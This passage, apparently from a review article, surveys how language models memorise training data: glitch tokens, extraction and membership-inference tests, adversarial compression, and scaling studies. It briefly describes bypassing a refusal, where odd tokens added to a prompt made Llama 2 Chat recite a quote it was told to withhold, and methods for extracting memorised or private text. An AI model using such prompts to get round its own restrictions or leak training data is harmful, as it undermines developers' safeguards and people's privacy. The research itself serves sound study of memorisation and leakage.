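
Neither study explains why a memorised passage follows the confusion. A model that no longer follows its instruction may revert to continuing documents, as it learned to do in pretraining. If so, repetition worked on ChatGPT by getting it out of its conversational role. This would also fit the low rate for repeated words in the table, because those models had no conversational role to leave. But repeated words extracted nothing from the three aligned models that Ko and colleagues tested, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

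Why a model recites one particular passage is equally unclear. In one example, Llama 2 answered a request to repeat the euro sign with "The Lord is my shepherd", the opening of Psalm 23. Other recited texts included encyclopaedia entries and standard wording from software download sites. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is but doesn't indicate which passage will come next.

### Glitch tokens

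Researchers have had more success explaining another oddity, in which a single unusual token makes a model respond strangely. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found it while studying embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at a model's input. Tokens with related meanings usually have similar embeddings, but near the centre of all the embeddings, Rumbelow and Watkins kept finding strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these two strings, it answered "distribute" for the first and "182" for the second.

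They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and retested the failures on ChatGPT. This left 374 problematic tokens. About 241 were fragments that the model completed, for example by turning "ignty" into "sovereignty". The other 133 or so produced stranger results, including evasions and insults.

Some of these tokens also produced different answers from run to run at temperature zero. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that no next token was clearly the most probable, so tiny rounding errors decided which one the model chose. This agrees with the later work on rounding described in the second section. *GlitchMiner* (2024) found that models have higher average entropy after glitch tokens than after normal ones.

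The likely cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges frequent neighbouring pairs into new tokens. Developers often build the tokenizer from a smaller collection of text than they use to train the model. A username that is common in the smaller collection may get its own token, but if it is rare in the training data, the model has little chance to learn what the token means.

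The programmer Simon Willison describes how GPT-4 misread the token " davidjl" as "JDL" and other strings. The token may come from the name of a Reddit user who wrote 163,477 posts in a forum for counting. A single document can also produce odd tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several in the StarCoder2 tokenizer to one file of solutions to a word game.

### Finding under-trained tokens automatically

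Land and Bartolo developed a method for finding these tokens without trying every one:

1. Check the tokenizer for tokens that ordinary text can never produce, and set them aside.
2. Rank the rest by signs of too little training. In many models, training shrinks all embeddings slightly at every step, and only tokens that appear in the text get updates that counteract this. A very small embedding therefore suggests a rare token. Models that use the same embeddings for input and output need a different test, which measures how closely a token's embedding points in the same direction as those of known unused tokens.
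3. Ask the model to repeat the most suspicious 2 percent, and confirm those to which it gives a probability below 1 percent.

They checked the method on OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. The signs in the second step closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the 993 most suspicious found 175 of those 191. Across the models they studied, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

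A comparison between two models supports the proposed cause, a mismatch between the data used to build the tokenizer and the data used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B uses a tokenizer built from the same collection as its training data, and only 10 of its 993 suspicious tokens failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and 178 failed. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause.

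The number of glitch tokens depends heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4 percent of its vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts any token that a model fails to repeat, spell or count the characters of correctly. By that standard, 17 percent of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B consists of glitch tokens, though some of these may be tokens that the model understands but whose letters it miscounts.

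Tang and colleagues also tried replacing each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters. For example, one model described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, but gave a relevant answer when the word was split into different tokens. Across ten models, this fixed 85 percent of glitch tokens. Only the division into tokens changed, so the fault in those cases lay in the token. Commercial models still have the problem, and Tang and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

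### What odd tokens revealed about gpt-oss

The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a family of open-weight models from 2025, describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) examined the models' embeddings and found about 936 tokens with very small ones, which suggests that these tokens never occurred in training. Most were reserved markers or bytes that normal text doesn't use.

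Some of the largest embeddings belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. This was unexpected, because rare tokens should have small embeddings, and Finke could not fully explain it. A reader objected that several factors affect an embedding's size, and that small embeddings indicate unused tokens only under certain training settings.

Finke's next test is less open to that objection. Finke asked the gpt-oss and GPT-5 models, which share most of their vocabulary, to translate 50 of these Chinese tokens. They translated some correctly and failed on many others. Claude 4 translated all of them, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate. A model can hardly translate a token it was never trained on, so the phrases that the OpenAI models translated correctly were probably in their training data. The failures are harder to interpret, because a token may have appeared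 in the training data too rarely for the model to learn it.

The test also doesn't show where the phrases came from. Recognised phrases tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with a rank correlation of 0.45. GitHub hosts spam that contains such phrases and lists of words for moderators to block. OpenAI's models could therefore have learned the phrases from GitHub, without training on the websites themselves.

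## How can recall be told apart from a good guess?

A model can output a passage from its training data without having memorised it, for instance when the prompt contains the passage. In the paper that proposes the stricter definition of extractable memorisation, Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an aligned open model, to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data. It repeated them exactly for 70.1 percent of the entries. It did the same for 70.6 percent of 3,000 entries written after its training data ended, which it can't have memorised.

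Nobody would seriously use this prompt to measure memorisation. Carlini and colleagues knew about the loophole when they tested GPT-2 in 2020, and avoided it by using only short prompts. But even with a short prompt, a model can produce text it hasn't memorised. A model that has written "1, 2, 3, 4" will probably continue to 100, and one that has written "I love you" several times will probably write it again, whether or not that text was in its training data.

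### The compression test

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a training passage as memorised if a prompt shorter than the passage makes the model produce it. They measure this with the adversarial compression ratio:

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the passage in tokens, and |*x*\*| is the length of the shortest prompt that produces it under greedy decoding. A ratio above 1 counts as memorisation because the prompt is too short to spell out the passage, so the model must supply the rest. A request to repeat a passage fails this test because the request is longer than the passage.

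Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a program searches for a short one:

1. Start with five random tokens.
2. Repeatedly swap tokens to make the passage more probable.
3. If the model produces the passage, start again with one token fewer. If it still doesn't after a set number of swaps, start again with five more.

The search found the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" for the 12-token sentence "To be or not to be, that is the question", so the ratio of sentence length to prompt length is 3.

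The search can also reveal text that a developer has tried to suppress. When instructed not to give famous quotes, Llama 2 7B Chat refused a request for one. After the researchers added a few odd tokens to the request, the model recited the quote.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked for false positives with random strings of tokens and with news sentences published after the models' training, and never found a ratio above 1. But Cooper and colleagues point out that these checks used only Pythia models, while the main results came from Llama 2 and Phi-1.5. Also, neither kind of text resembles a famous quotation.

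Cooper and colleagues therefore tried two quotations from sport on Llama 2 13B. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's well-known line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", they found a 14-token prompt that produced the line's 17 tokens, a ratio of 1.21. For a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, they found a 22-token prompt that produced 23 tokens, a ratio of 1.05. By the test's rule, Llama 2 had memorised both quotations, although Brunson made his remark years after the model was trained.

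This counterexample is weaker than it sounds, because Cooper and colleagues had to relax the condition for success. In 11 of their 16 runs, the published program accepted prompts that didn't produce the passage, as long as they gave its tokens an average probability of at least 0.9. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only a 9 percent chance of the whole sentence, so the prompt may not meet the original definition. The prompt also contained several of Brunson's own words, including "worst", "think" and "scenario".

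Even so, there is a general reason to distrust a threshold of 1. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token of an arbitrary prompt can carry up to 15 bits of information. Ordinary English needs far fewer bits per token, because a good model can predict much of it. A prompt of 22 arbitrary tokens may therefore carry enough information to specify a new 23-token sentence. As with Cowen's toothpick, much of the information could be in the prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues also allow other thresholds, such as the ratio that an ordinary file compressor achieves on the same passage.

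### Completing text removed from training

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave them the first 25 tokens of every training document, and noted which documents the models continued exactly for another 25 tokens. They then deleted those 50-token passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the deleted passages.

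That seems to make completion poor evidence of memorisation. But the researchers had deleted only exact copies, so a copy with a different date or an extra comma stayed in the data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment's design on OLMo 2 1B and found that the passages this model completed included many software licences and other boilerplate, which often exist in many slightly different versions. When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, only about 1 percent of the passages survived. They attribute the remaining completions to shorter overlaps with the training data and to simple patterns, such as counting.

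Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training passage is effectively training data, so a model that completes it has memorised it. They add that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates from the text they treated as unseen. This criticism is fair for the 40 percent figure but not for Liu and colleagues' whole paper, which used the stricter filter and names near-duplicates as a cause. The two teams largely agree about what happened. Liu and colleagues mainly object to the common rule that a text was in the training data if it shares a run of *n* tokens with that data.

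Their second experiment is harder to explain by near-duplicates. They fine-tuned models on datasets that contained no run of *n* tokens from a target text, for example by including only shorter pieces of it, and the models could then complete the target. A dataset of short pieces may contain nothing within a few edits of a 50-token passage, so a rule that tolerates small differences could still classify the passage as unseen.

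Yet the person who built the dataset needed the whole text to cut it up. Liu and colleagues conclude that no choice of *n* is adequate, because rules based on overlap ignore information that enters the data in other ways. Ordinary web pages are unlikely to be cut up like this by accident. The problem matters more if a developer wants to train on a text and deny it.

### The conformal test

In a matched comparison, researchers run the same test on passages from the training data and on similar passages from outside it. Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a conformal test, which judges a new observation by its rank among earlier ones and lets the tester choose the false-positive rate in advance:

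1. Choose the candidates, which are passages known or suspected to be in the training data.
2. Choose *N* controls in the same way, with the same source, format and length, but from text known to be outside the training data.
3. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the prompts and the score. The score is usually the generation probability of the suffix.
4. Choose the acceptable false-positive rate, α, before seeing any scores.
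5. Score the controls *W*<sub>1</sub> to *W*<sub>*N*</sub> and each candidate *s*, and compute the candidate's *p*-value:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\left|\{i:\text{score}(W_i)\ge\text{score}(s)\}\right|}{N+1}$$

6. Call the candidate memorised if its *p*-value is at most α.

Suppose a tester has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If three controls score at least as high as the candidate, the *p*-value is 4/1,000, or 0.004, and the tester can call the passage memorised. The tester can still do so with nine such controls, which give a *p*-value of exactly 0.01, but not with ten, which give 0.011. The candidate therefore has to score higher than the tenth-highest control.

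If the candidate were an unseen passage chosen the same way as the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would have a 1 percent chance of landing in the top ten. This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties can only make the test stricter.

The method needs no special rule for the "repeat this" prompt. The controls score as highly as the candidates, so the threshold rises and no passage stands out. The same applies to counting and other predictable text if the controls include text of the same kind.

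The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With *N* controls, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*N*+1), or about 2 percent for 50 controls.

The false-positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 999 controls and a 1 percent target, the true rate for a particular set will usually be between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. The rate applies to each candidate separately, so testing 5,000 unseen passages would produce about 50 false claims. The simplest correction limits the chance of even one false claim, but keeping that chance at 0.1 percent for 5,000 candidates would require about five million controls, which is impractical.

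The yardstick's second condition requires a known error rate. The conformal test meets it only for false positives, and only if the controls are well matched. The test does not estimate how much memorised text it misses.

### Ten tokens or fifty?

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base model OLMo 2 32B. Their candidates were 5,000 passages in the model's training data from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, and their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was a 50-token prefix. The last two rows of the table use generation probabilities and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

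| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy matches, training passages | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of the greedy test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a candidate must exceed | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Candidates above it, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The earlier 24 percent figure for ten-token suffixes comes from the first two rows. In that sense, about a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. All the candidates were in the training data, so the figure doesn't show which completions were only good guesses. But a researcher who tested only training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54 percent to memorisation.

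The false-positive rate for 50-token suffixes comes from a single control that the model completed. That control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so the true rate is probably even lower.

The last row reverses the order of the first. Many ten-token endings are so predictable that a candidate needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out. Unseen 50-token endings almost never have a high probability, so even a probability of 1 in 100,000 is unusual. The longer test yields fewer exact copies but more passages that can be shown to be memorised. Cooper and colleagues criticise several studies that count much shorter matches, in one case only five words long, without testing any unseen text.

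### Memorised but out of reach

A single book has no larger population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They paired books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They set the threshold for each pair at the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token suffix in the later book, rounded up to a power of ten.

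Quotations from older works first had to be removed from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen in training. A single well-memorised quotation could have pushed the threshold close to 1.

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the thresholds ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>. A 50-token passage whose tokens have an average probability of 0.38 has a total probability of only about 10<sup>−21</sup>. If a passage of the same length in the older book averages 0.5 per token, its total probability is about 9 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, almost a million times the 10<sup>−21</sup> threshold, so the model evidently predicts it better than anything in the unseen book.

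A user would still almost never see it, because a 95 percent chance of getting it even once would take about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> queries. Such a passage meets the stricter definition's first requirement, which is a score above the threshold, but not the second, which is near-certain reproduction within a realistic number of queries. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5 percent of the text met the first requirement, but only 12.3 percent could be sampled word for word within 100,000 queries.

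The second requirement depends on the extraction method, because random sampling isn't always the method that needs the least computation. The beam search described earlier recovered some passages that 100,000 samples would probably have missed, using about as much computation as 20 samples. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow any procedure that uses a comparable amount of computation. A better search could make some passages extractable without changing the model.

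The book comparison gives weaker evidence than the conformal test. It has no stated false-positive rate, and its threshold depends on the highest score in one control book, so a longer or more conventional control book might have set a higher threshold. Cooper and colleagues partly address this by also applying the strictest threshold, 10<sup>−21</sup>, to all the books. Even when a passage scores above the threshold, the model may have learned it from a quotation elsewhere rather than from the book itself.

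### How similar must the controls be?

A matched comparison needs controls that are absent from the training data but otherwise similar to the candidates. Failing these two requirements biases the result in opposite directions. If some controls contain training text, they raise the threshold and hide real memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found old text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. At the strictest setting, where the threshold is the highest control score, removing those 12 raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44 to 3.06 percent.

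If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the tester claims too much memorisation. Using later text as a control makes this likely. Suppose a Wikipedia entry from 2022 names three people who appear in hundreds of the model's other training documents, and the model gives each name a probability of one half. A similar entry from 2024 names three newcomers, and the model gives each name a probability of one in a thousand. The names alone make the older passage 125 million times as probable, even if the model has memorised neither entry. Such a gap could matter a great deal when thresholds are as low as those for the books.

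*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes work by Meeus and colleagues on widely used test sets that divided seen from unseen text after the models had been trained. A program that only counted words could separate the two groups almost perfectly, without using the language model. Running a similar program on candidates and controls would be an easy way to check how well they match.

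The best controls would be passages that a developer withheld at random before training, because they would differ from the candidates only by chance. Outsiders can rarely arrange this. Some authors, such as Arthur Conan Doyle, are dead, so there is no later text by them to use either. In such cases, Cooper and colleagues suggest using other mysteries or general English prose, and describing the claim as relative to that looser comparison.

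The ratio that Tiwari and colleagues use to filter out common suffixes does not require unseen text. They also applied it to a benchmark whose 100-token passages each occur only once in the training data, and classified around 40 percent of the sequences as statistically common. A passage that occurs only once can still have a common suffix, because the suffix may occur elsewhere after other prefixes.

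The two methods can therefore classify the same text differently without either being wrong. A model may have memorised a paragraph of a software licence and produce it after many different openings. Tiwari and colleagues' measure could classify the paragraph as common, and a matched comparison could classify it as memorised. Their measure is better for testing whether a model links a name to a particular record, while the matched comparison is better for testing whether the model has encoded the wording at all.

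### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to determine whether a passage was in a model's training data, whether or not the model can be made to recite it. The conformal test is one form of it. The strongest forms compare models instead of passages. In the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, the tester trains many reference models, some with the passage and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. The tester then computes

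$$\Lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{score}\mid\text{trained with the passage})}{\Pr(\text{score}\mid\text{trained without it})}$$

In an invented example, the passage's log probability averages −30 in models trained with it and −40 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. A score of −29 from the model under test is about 43 times as likely if the model was trained with the passage as if it wasn't, which is strong evidence that it was. If the averages were only one unit apart, no plausible score would settle the question.

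This method doesn't need similar passages, because every model receives the same one. But the reference models have to be trained in the same way as the tested model, which is difficult when its developer keeps the training data and procedure secret. With 256 reference models, the tester can't directly measure false-positive rates below about 0.4 percent, and for lower rates has to rely on the shape of the fitted curve.

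Al Sahili and colleagues report that Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA in 2025 on language models with up to a billion parameters. The attack could succeed, but only to a limited extent when the models saw each training example only once, which is the more realistic case. One exposure may simply change the model too little to separate the two curves. Hayes and colleagues also found that a passage's vulnerability to membership inference did not directly correspond to its risk of extraction, so neither test can replace the other. A billion parameters is small by current standards, and repeating the experiment on a production model would mean training it many times.

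Attacks that need less computation use only the model under test. Al Sahili and colleagues report that such attacks often did little better than guessing when Duan and colleagues drew passages from inside and outside the training data from the same collection.

A weak attack might still help someone choose among several possible extractions, and Al Sahili and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 1.3B. They gave the model 1,000 prefixes from its training data, generated 20 candidate suffixes for each, and ranked the candidates by various membership scores. The simplest score, the model's probability for the suffix, put the true suffix first for 50.7 percent of the prefixes with the best generation method and 38.8 percent with the worst. The choice of score mattered less than the generation method. A few of the more elaborate scores gave small, consistent improvements, most made little difference,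 and some did worse.

Comparison with file compression helped a great deal in the 2020 study of GPT-2, but those researchers were searching through unrelated samples, many of them repetitive. Al Sahili and colleagues compared different continuations of the same genuine training prefix, so a filter for repetitive text had less to remove.

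## What decides which passages a model memorises?

A model memorises some training passages, but most others leave no recoverable trace. Larger models memorise more, and a model is more likely to memorise text that occurs more often in its training data. Longer prompts also let testers recover more memorised text, but they don't change what the model has stored.

### Size, repetition and prompt length

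Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured all three effects in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. A random sample of the Pile would contain hardly any heavily repeated passages, so for each of ten lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, they picked 1,000 passages at each of many levels of repetition, up to about 900 copies. They then ran the discoverable-extraction test, with the last 50 tokens of each passage as the suffix.

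The share of passages completed rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size *N*:

$$\text{share}(N)=\text{share}(N_0)+0.19\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40 percent. The fitted line therefore gives about 21 percent for the smallest model and 53 percent for the largest, and each doubling in size adds about six percentage points. The fit has an *R*² of 0.998, though a high value is less impressive with only four models. The line can't continue indefinitely, because it would reach 100 percent at just under two trillion parameters.

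These shares are high because the sample contains so much repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed 7 percent of 1,000-token passages and the smallest completed 4 percent.

Larger GPT-Neo models complete more passages from their training data, and most of this increase must come from memorisation rather than better guessing. Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data, and the larger ones did little better than the smaller ones. A GPT-2 model of similar size to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed only about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated phrases and other predictable text.

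Prompt length had a similar effect, because a longer prompt identifies the passage more precisely. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33 percent of the passages from 50-token prompts and 65 percent from 450-token prompts, a gain of about ten percentage points for each doubling of prompt length.

Repetition also had a roughly logarithmic effect on memorisation in GPT-Neo, but not in every model family. T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, completed passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. Most passages in the less repeated group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

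Comparisons between model families are also difficult. The OPT models were trained on data similar to GPT-Neo's, but their developers had removed duplicates and left out parts of the Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has about 500 times fewer parameters. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the data had been carefully prepared or because its content was slightly different.

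*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) infers that memorisation approaches a limit as models grow, because the number of fully memorised sentences grew more between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters than between 2.8 and 12 billion. But the first increase is 40-fold and the second only about fourfold, so the logarithmic relation predicts the same pattern without any limit.

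### Removing duplicates

Many repeated passages are licences or website boilerplate, which may be easier to learn than other text even without the repetition. To find out whether repetition itself causes memorisation, researchers have to vary the number of copies of a passage.

Lee and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the web collection C4 and another on a version of C4 from which they had deleted repeated 50-token strings. When Carlini and colleagues tested both models on passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, the first completed 3.6 percent of them and the second 1.2 percent. The retraining experiments on privacy leaks described in the first section also suggest that repetition causes memorisation, so repetition meets the yardstick's fourth condition, a cause confirmed by intervention.

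Deduplication did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some copies, since any practical filter for hundreds of gigabytes of text has to use a simple definition of a duplicate.

### Inserting chosen texts at random

A stricter experiment is to decide at random how often each text will appear in the training data, and then train a model on that data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, did this with book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies, chat logs and test questions. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. They also removed 7,540 training documents that matched the chosen texts, to keep the counts accurate.

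The main experiment has eight models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens), and training with or without the inserted texts. The inserted texts total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller training set.

The texts assigned zero copies are the randomly withheld controls described as necessary in the previous section. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing inserted texts from these controls using the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

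| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Passages that appeared once in the training data showed hardly any sign of memorisation, while those that appeared 64 times showed unmistakable signs. At 16 copies, the kind of text made a large difference, so the number of copies alone does not decide what a model memorises.

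Measuring loss also detects memorisation too weak for recitation. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably lower the model's loss on it, but exact reproduction increased only with 16 or more copies.

With the same inserted texts, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole training set, and they recommend diluting sensitive data with more text. They tested only two sizes of training set, so their results show the direction of the effect but not whether five times as much data offsets five times as many copies. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) also found less memorisation with more training data, in much smaller models. Adding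 text protects any given passage, but it also introduces new passages that the model might memorise.

Timing mattered too. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, each with all the insertions in a single half or quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the model learned them and then forgot them, and by the end of training it showed no memorisation in the researchers' tests. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout. Packing the copies more closely together could explain part of that increase, but not the difference between the first and last quarters, where the packing was the same.

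This seems to contradict an earlier finding that a passage's position in the training data does not affect whether Pythia models memorise it. Both results could be right. Copies of a repeated text are scattered through ordinary training data, so the position of any one copy may matter little, whereas Wei and colleagues moved all the copies together. Nobody has tested this explanation directly in either set of models.

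### How many bits can a model hold?

Every model has a finite number of parameters, so there must be a limit to what it can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that limit by training small models on random data:

1. Generate sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log<sub>2</sub> 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704.
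2. Train a model on *n* of these sequences for a million steps.
3. Work out how many bits it would take to write down each sequence *x* with the model's help. This is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives the sequence.
4. Add up the bits saved:

$$\text{memorised bits}=704\,n-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr)$$

5. Repeat with more sequences until the total stops rising. The highest total is the model's capacity.

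No sequence helps to predict another, so the model can save bits only by memorising.

One of the models, with 6.86 million parameters stored in the 16-bit format BF16, memorised a total of 25.1 million bits, or 3.66 bits per parameter. That is about 3.1 megabytes, enough for some 35,700 complete sequences, while the weights themselves take up 13.7 megabytes. Morris and colleagues estimate 3.6 bits per parameter overall for this type of model. Training in 32-bit precision doubled the storage but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra digits evidently hold little memorised data.

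Other experiments have given different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented facts instead of random tokens.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied small sets of weights added to a finished model and measured 2.00 bits stored per added parameter in one case. It describes its estimates as lower bounds because training was short. With the largest datasets, several measurements were zero because no sequence had been learned well enough to count. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that training may not find the best use of the parameters. All these figures measure how much a particular training procedure stored, so the 3.6 bits should not be treated as a constant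 for every language model.

### Is extraction from large datasets only good guessing?

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much, so the model can't have memorised most of it.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, split into 64-token sequences with every duplicate removed. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate on 10,000 sequences the models had never seen. They conclude that, for large deduplicated datasets, "all successful training data extraction is attributable to generalization".

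Other studies limit how far this conclusion extends. Ordinary training data contains duplicates, and on such data GPT-Neo completed far more passages than GPT-2 did. In the matched comparison in the previous section, OLMo 2 also produced many more exact 50-token completions for training passages than for unseen ones. The Hubble results are consistent with both the conclusion and these other findings, because a single copy of a passage left almost no trace and 64 copies left an obvious one.

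Even without duplicates, a model may have memorised some training sequences when its average success rates on training and unseen sequences are similar. If the success rate on the 10,000 unseen sequences were 1 percent, its standard error would be 0.1 percentage points. Memorising one training sequence in every thousand would raise the training average by about the same amount, so it could be hard to detect.

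A limit on the total also doesn't show how a model divides its capacity among passages. Suppose that memorising a 50-token passage takes 100 bits beyond what the model can predict from general knowledge. If the 8-billion-parameter model used its 3.6 gigabytes for nothing else, it could store 288 million such passages, or only 0.1 percent of 15 trillion training tokens. A model can therefore memorise a very large number of passages even if it is far too small to memorise most of its training data.

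The capacity estimate helps to forecast averages. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts how well membership inference will work from the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its training set. They tested it on larger models, choosing training sets that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 means guessing. The actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98 for one with about 124 million. Apart from the 0.66, the curve predicted these new cases well, but it doesn't predict which passages a model will memorise.

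### Forecasting single passages

Developers with private records in their training data need to know whether a large model will memorise those particular records. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether developers could predict this from a small model or an early copy of the large one. Scaling laws similarly use small models to predict a large model's loss.

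The researchers used the Pythia models, which all saw the same data in the same order. They ran the discoverable-extraction test with prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens, and used each lower-compute model's list of memorised passages to predict which passages the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model would memorise. Precision is the share of the predicted passages that the large model memorised. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised passages that the prediction included.

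| Source of the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Pythia 1.0B | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| Pythia 12B, 16% of the way through training | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Pythia 12B, 58% of the way through | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 12B, 86% of the way through | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If the large model memorises 1,000 passages, the 6.9-billion-parameter model correctly predicts 795 of them and misses 205. It also flags about 104 passages that the large model does not memorise. These false alarms create some extra work for a developer, but the misses matter more because they can lead to the release of a model that leaks private data.

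Good recall required a large part of the cost of the final training run. Among the cheaper options, a small model trained to the end was better value than an early copy of the large one. Pythia 1.0B has slightly higher recall than the 12-billion-parameter model 16 percent of the way through training, and costs about half as much to train to that point. (An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the early copies because of an error in the analysis.)

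The test itself may account for some of the misses. A small model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right still counts as not having memorised the passage. A forecast based on the probability the model assigns to the passage might give earlier warning.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

The forecasts may also be poor because models reproduce different passages for different reasons. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, divided the text that Pythia models memorised into three groups:

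- Recited text has at least six copies in the training data. It includes software licences, religious texts and website boilerplate.
- Reconstructed text follows a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a rising series of numbers. A model can complete it without having seen it.
- Recollected text is everything else, so it is rare and follows neither of those patterns.

Recited text made up most of the memorised passages at every model size, but the share of recollected text rose from 4.5 percent in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3 percent in the 12-billion-parameter one. This helps to explain why predictions based on small models have high precision but low recall. Small models mostly memorise text that is easy for any model to memorise, so they are little help in predicting which rare passages only a larger model will memorise.

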